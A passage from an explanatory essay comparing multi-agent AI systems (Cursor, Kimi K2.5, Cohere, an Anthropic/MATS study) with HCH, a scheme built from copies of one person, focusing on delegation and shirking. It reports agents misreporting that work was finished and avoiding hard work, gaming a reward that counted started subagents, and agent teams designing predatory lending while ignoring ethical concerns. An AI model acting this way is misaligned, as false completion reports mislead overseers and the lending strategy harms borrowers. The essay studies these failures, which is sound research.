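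| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

Each score comes from one run of 20 questions, so the drops between depth 1 and depth 2 are weak evidence. DeepSeek went from finding 17 hidden phrases to 14, and Kimi K2's drop on OOLONG amounts to one question. DeepSeek scored zero without recursion because it wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format, even though it had found the answers. Its jump to 42.1 therefore doesn't show that recursion helped it reason.

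DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, an increase much too large to be chance. Yet it used fewer tokens (words or parts of words) at depth 2 than at depth 1, about 20,100 compared with 25,200. Wang attributes this to some runs crashing early and others getting stuck in loops of repeated calls.

In one OOLONG run at depth 2, DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes producing 11,715 tokens. It labelled the entries, counted the labels and compared the totals, but kept making new calls to verify answers it already had. Its final output was in the wrong format.

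This agent had the opposite fault to the ones in ReDel's chains, because it did the work and then kept checking it. The depth limit didn't help, because an agent can make any number of calls one after another without going deeper. A limit on the total number of calls would have stopped it. Each check might have been reasonable on its own, just as each question about method seems reasonable to a copy who wants to be surer before answering.

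An instance can also fail by losing track of the text. The hidden phrases were arbitrary "magic numbers", and at depth 2 DeepSeek once answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make atomic nuclei especially stable, and they had nothing to do with the text. A human copy could make the same kind of mistake if it received a subquestion without enough context and the subquestion resembled a question it knew.

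### Leaving the hard tasks to others

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, described an experiment with hundreds of agents working on the same software project. Wilson Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file while using it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

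After Lin's team replaced the locks, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems, and the agents stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

The agents behaved more like Darley and Latané's bystanders than like pure delegators, since they didn't hand the hard tasks to anyone but left them on a list that everyone could see. HCH has no such list, because each question goes to a particular copy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as lasting peers without a hierarchy.

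Cursor solved most of the problem by making delegation more like HCH. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the final design. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. If it can divide its area, it starts subplanners, each fully responsible for a smaller part, and they can start subplanners of their own. Workers each carry out a single task and report back, including any doubts and departures from the plan. The system ran for a week without help and committed about 1,000 code changes per hour at its peak.

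In an intermediate design, a single lead agent had to plan, delegate, review, combine the results and decide when the project was finished. It started doing the work itself, refused to create more than a few narrow tasks and announced that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles. A copy in HCH has nearly all of those roles too, since it must decide whether to delegate, write the subquestions, judge the replies and combine them, possibly within fifteen minutes.

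Agents of equal standing sometimes do the hard parts of a task. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to work without a coordinator, and each usually took on the problem that seemed most obvious next. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Taking the next obvious problem may work well for a compiler, but in a question about future people the obvious parts are the factual ones, and the agents could leave the judgment undone.

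The Cursor agents avoided difficult work even though they had no boss to fear. A report by The Decoder on Cursor's later experiments suggests one reason is that they were used to working on existing software under human supervision, where they had learned to leave core code alone. Cursor therefore gave them explicit permission to change code outside their own area, even if this temporarily broke something. Wentworth expects people to bring similar reflexes into HCH.

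Training can also teach agents to shirk. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines pairs in which one agent plans how to approach a problem and the other does the reasoning. It measures an agent's contribution by how much its steps affect the reasoning that follows, which is similar to measuring what would change if a copy were removed from the tree. After the agents trained together, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the planner. It often returned a blank and left the planner to manage without it, which led to wrong answers.

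The reasoning agent had contributed more before the training. Telling the trained agents not to give trivial replies raised their score by only 0.6 points, and the reasoning agent's influence stayed below its original level. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such training methods, links this behaviour to shared rewards. If all the agents get the same credit for a right answer, one that adds nothing receives the same reward as the others, so it becomes idle without any of the feelings that make people avoid work.

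### Rewarding useful delegation

Some agents have to learn to delegate at all. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe a main agent that can start helpers, called subagents, and run many of them at once. A common failure in training was "serial collapse", in which the main agent did everything itself. The developers added a reward for starting subagents, but this encouraged the agent to start a great many of them without dividing the task in any meaningful way. So they added another reward, for subagents that finished their work. The total was

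reward = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish,

where r_perf measures success on the original task, r_parallel rewards starting subagents and r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, until only success on the task counts. This is sensible, because an agent could still collect both extra rewards by starting dozens of subagents with tasks too easy to fail.

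Only the main agent learns. The subagents are fixed versions of the model from earlier in training, so they can't learn to shirk the way the reasoning agent did. The Kimi Team fixed them for a different reason. The final result is a poor guide to how well each subagent worked, because the answer can be right even if some of them did poor work, or wrong even if some did good work.

The developers also limited the agent's time in a way that discourages pure delegation. They count "critical steps", which for each stage of the work are the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose a task takes 60 steps and delegating takes one. An agent that does the task alone uses 60 critical steps. If it hands the whole task to one subagent, it uses 61. If it splits the task equally among three, it uses 1 + 20 = 21, or 22 with a step to combine the results.

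This measure avoids the flaw in Lyu and colleagues' reward, which gave full credit for delegating an entire task. But it only measures time, so ninety idle subagents running alongside three useful ones wouldn't add to the count if they finished before the useful ones.

The training did produce useful delegation. On broad searches, the team of agents was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and a score that combines accuracy and completeness rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But the number of helpers is a poor guide to their usefulness. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time.

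### What agents delegate now

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents had written in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. According to the technical report, the agents wrote the statements to prove, checked each other's statements and then proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but their only mathematical contribution was the one-line statement of the goal.

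This closely resembles Vaniver's picture of copies who ask each other for lemmas, but without the duplicated proofs that worried him. The agents used a platform from DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, that kept all the statements in one shared tree and recorded how they depended on each other. The proof checker also made idleness easy to detect because it rejects incomplete proofs. And the agents could follow an existing proof of the theorem, whereas nobody has an argument to follow for the question about future people.

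Teams have kept growing since. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes how Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system with storage, windows and a login screen. A thousand Fable agents also produced a computer-checked version of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Agents can now delegate at this scale without the work stopping, whatever ReDel's chains showed about the models of 2024.

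An October 2026 experiment by the AI company Cohere gives a better idea of how much an agent gains from copies of itself and which work it should do itself. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* reports that Cohere asked agents to recreate 200 programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. An agent working alone with the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average. A leader with workers, all using the same model, passed 61.8%.

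Cohere then told the agents to research and plan first, then write the code, then check it. The lone agent's score rose to 57.7% and the team's to 63.1%. The better instructions raised the lone agent's score by more than half as much as using a team had before. The teams cost four to seven times as much to run as the lone agent.

The leader did as well when it delegated only the research and planning, and wrote and checked the code itself. It scored 63.6% at a cost of $249, compared with 63.2% and $510 when workers took part in every stage. The workers explored different parts of the program, and the leader could then write the code with an understanding of the whole program. This resembles the rule that a copy should ask for facts and arguments but make the decision itself.

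In teams with cheaper workers, the score kept rising as Cohere increased the number of researchers from two to sixteen, but it fell slightly when more than four workers wrote or checked code, because each got a smaller fragment of the plan. The best way to divide the work also depends on the task. On a second benchmark, which gave agents a description of what to build, delegating the coding worked best in eight of ten kinds of team. Cohere treats that result as tentative, because a lone agent already passed every test on 12 of the 16 tasks.

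Developers also limit delegation directly. Kimi allows up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* reports that developers' current methods include strictly limiting the number of hand-offs and using as few agents as a task requires. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises on when to use fewer subagents and return their work to the main agent. Cursor, by contrast, had to get its planners to create more tasks. Lin found that they created only a few when told to generate "many tasks", while a range of 20 to 100 led them to attempt much more.

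Helpers in these products are often different models rather than copies. In July 2026 Anthropic recommended that its expensive model Fable 5 plan the work and leave the rest to the cheaper Sonnet 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, this gave 96% of Fable 5's performance on a web-research benchmark at 46% of the cost. Alternatively, Sonnet 5 can do the work and consult Fable 5 about once per task. Both arrangements divide the work according to the models' differences in price and ability. Copies in HCH have no such basis for dividing work, since the next copy is no cheaper or more capable.

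### When nobody considers the whole question

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can test. A study by Anthropic and MATS, an AI safety research programme, used tasks that come closer to hard judgments. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that the researchers gave agents 12 simulated tasks, ten in business consulting and two in software. On every task, teams did better than a single agent at the commercial goal but worse by an ethical standard.

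In one task, a bank wanted to increase its profits from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a strategy aimed at people in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

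The researchers blame the way the teams divided the work. Agents who gathered information or calculated projections considered only their own part of the problem. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations.

HCH could fail in the same way, even if the person is scrupulous. A copy that is asked which customers bring in the most money may not know what the bank intends to do with the answer, so it can do its part honestly and well without seeing the question that would have troubled it. The top copy does see that question, but it may spend its fifteen minutes combining figures, and nothing in a report on profitable customers would remind it of the problem unless another copy mentioned it.

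The ethical gap was much smaller for teams using Claude Opus 4.5 than for those using the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. The researchers stress that the danger also depends on how the organisation is set up.

Infobae reports a finding from Emory University and Stanford that teams of agents performed worse than their most capable member, even when that member had been identified, because they tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's. Larger teams compromised more. This bears on copies of one person because, although they have equal ability, one may happen to find the right book. If the copy that delegated the task averages that reply with nine uninformed ones, much of the benefit will be lost.

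### From agents to human copies

Instances of a model share a policy in almost the same sense as copies of a person, so every instance in a chain can hold the same mistaken belief about the next one. ReDel's chains show that this happens in practice. This is surprising because language models usually choose their words partly at random, which should give each agent some chance of breaking the chain. Copies of a person in identical surroundings wouldn't have that chance if they all saw the same question.

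The rates are very weak evidence about people, because how often agents delegate depends on their training. Training led the reasoning agent to return blanks and Kimi's main agent to use helpers. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said the company now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for exchanging messages, and encourages them to pursue goals together. A person can practise delegating, as the participants in Ought's Relay project did, but nobody can adjust a person's habits over thousands of training rounds.

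People also differ from these agents in what they remember. A ReDel agent knew little about the system it belonged to beyond its instructions, so it could easily be wrong about its child's tools. A person told once that every copy has the same abilities and the same machine will remember this at every node, which should prevent the most common cause of undercommitment in ReDel. People are also unlikely to read so much in fifteen minutes that they forget their question. But they also remember times when passing a problem to somebody else worked out well, which may encourage them to do it again.

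Motives are the hardest thing to compare between the agents and people. The agents had no careers to protect and no evident reason to fear embarrassment, yet some still avoided difficult tasks. This suggests that removing blame from HCH wouldn't be enough to make copies take on such tasks. People also have their own reasons to avoid them, including the dread of regret. Boredom may be an advantage here, because few people would spend twelve minutes rechecking a finished count, though someone who wants to be certain about future people might keep checking for much longer.
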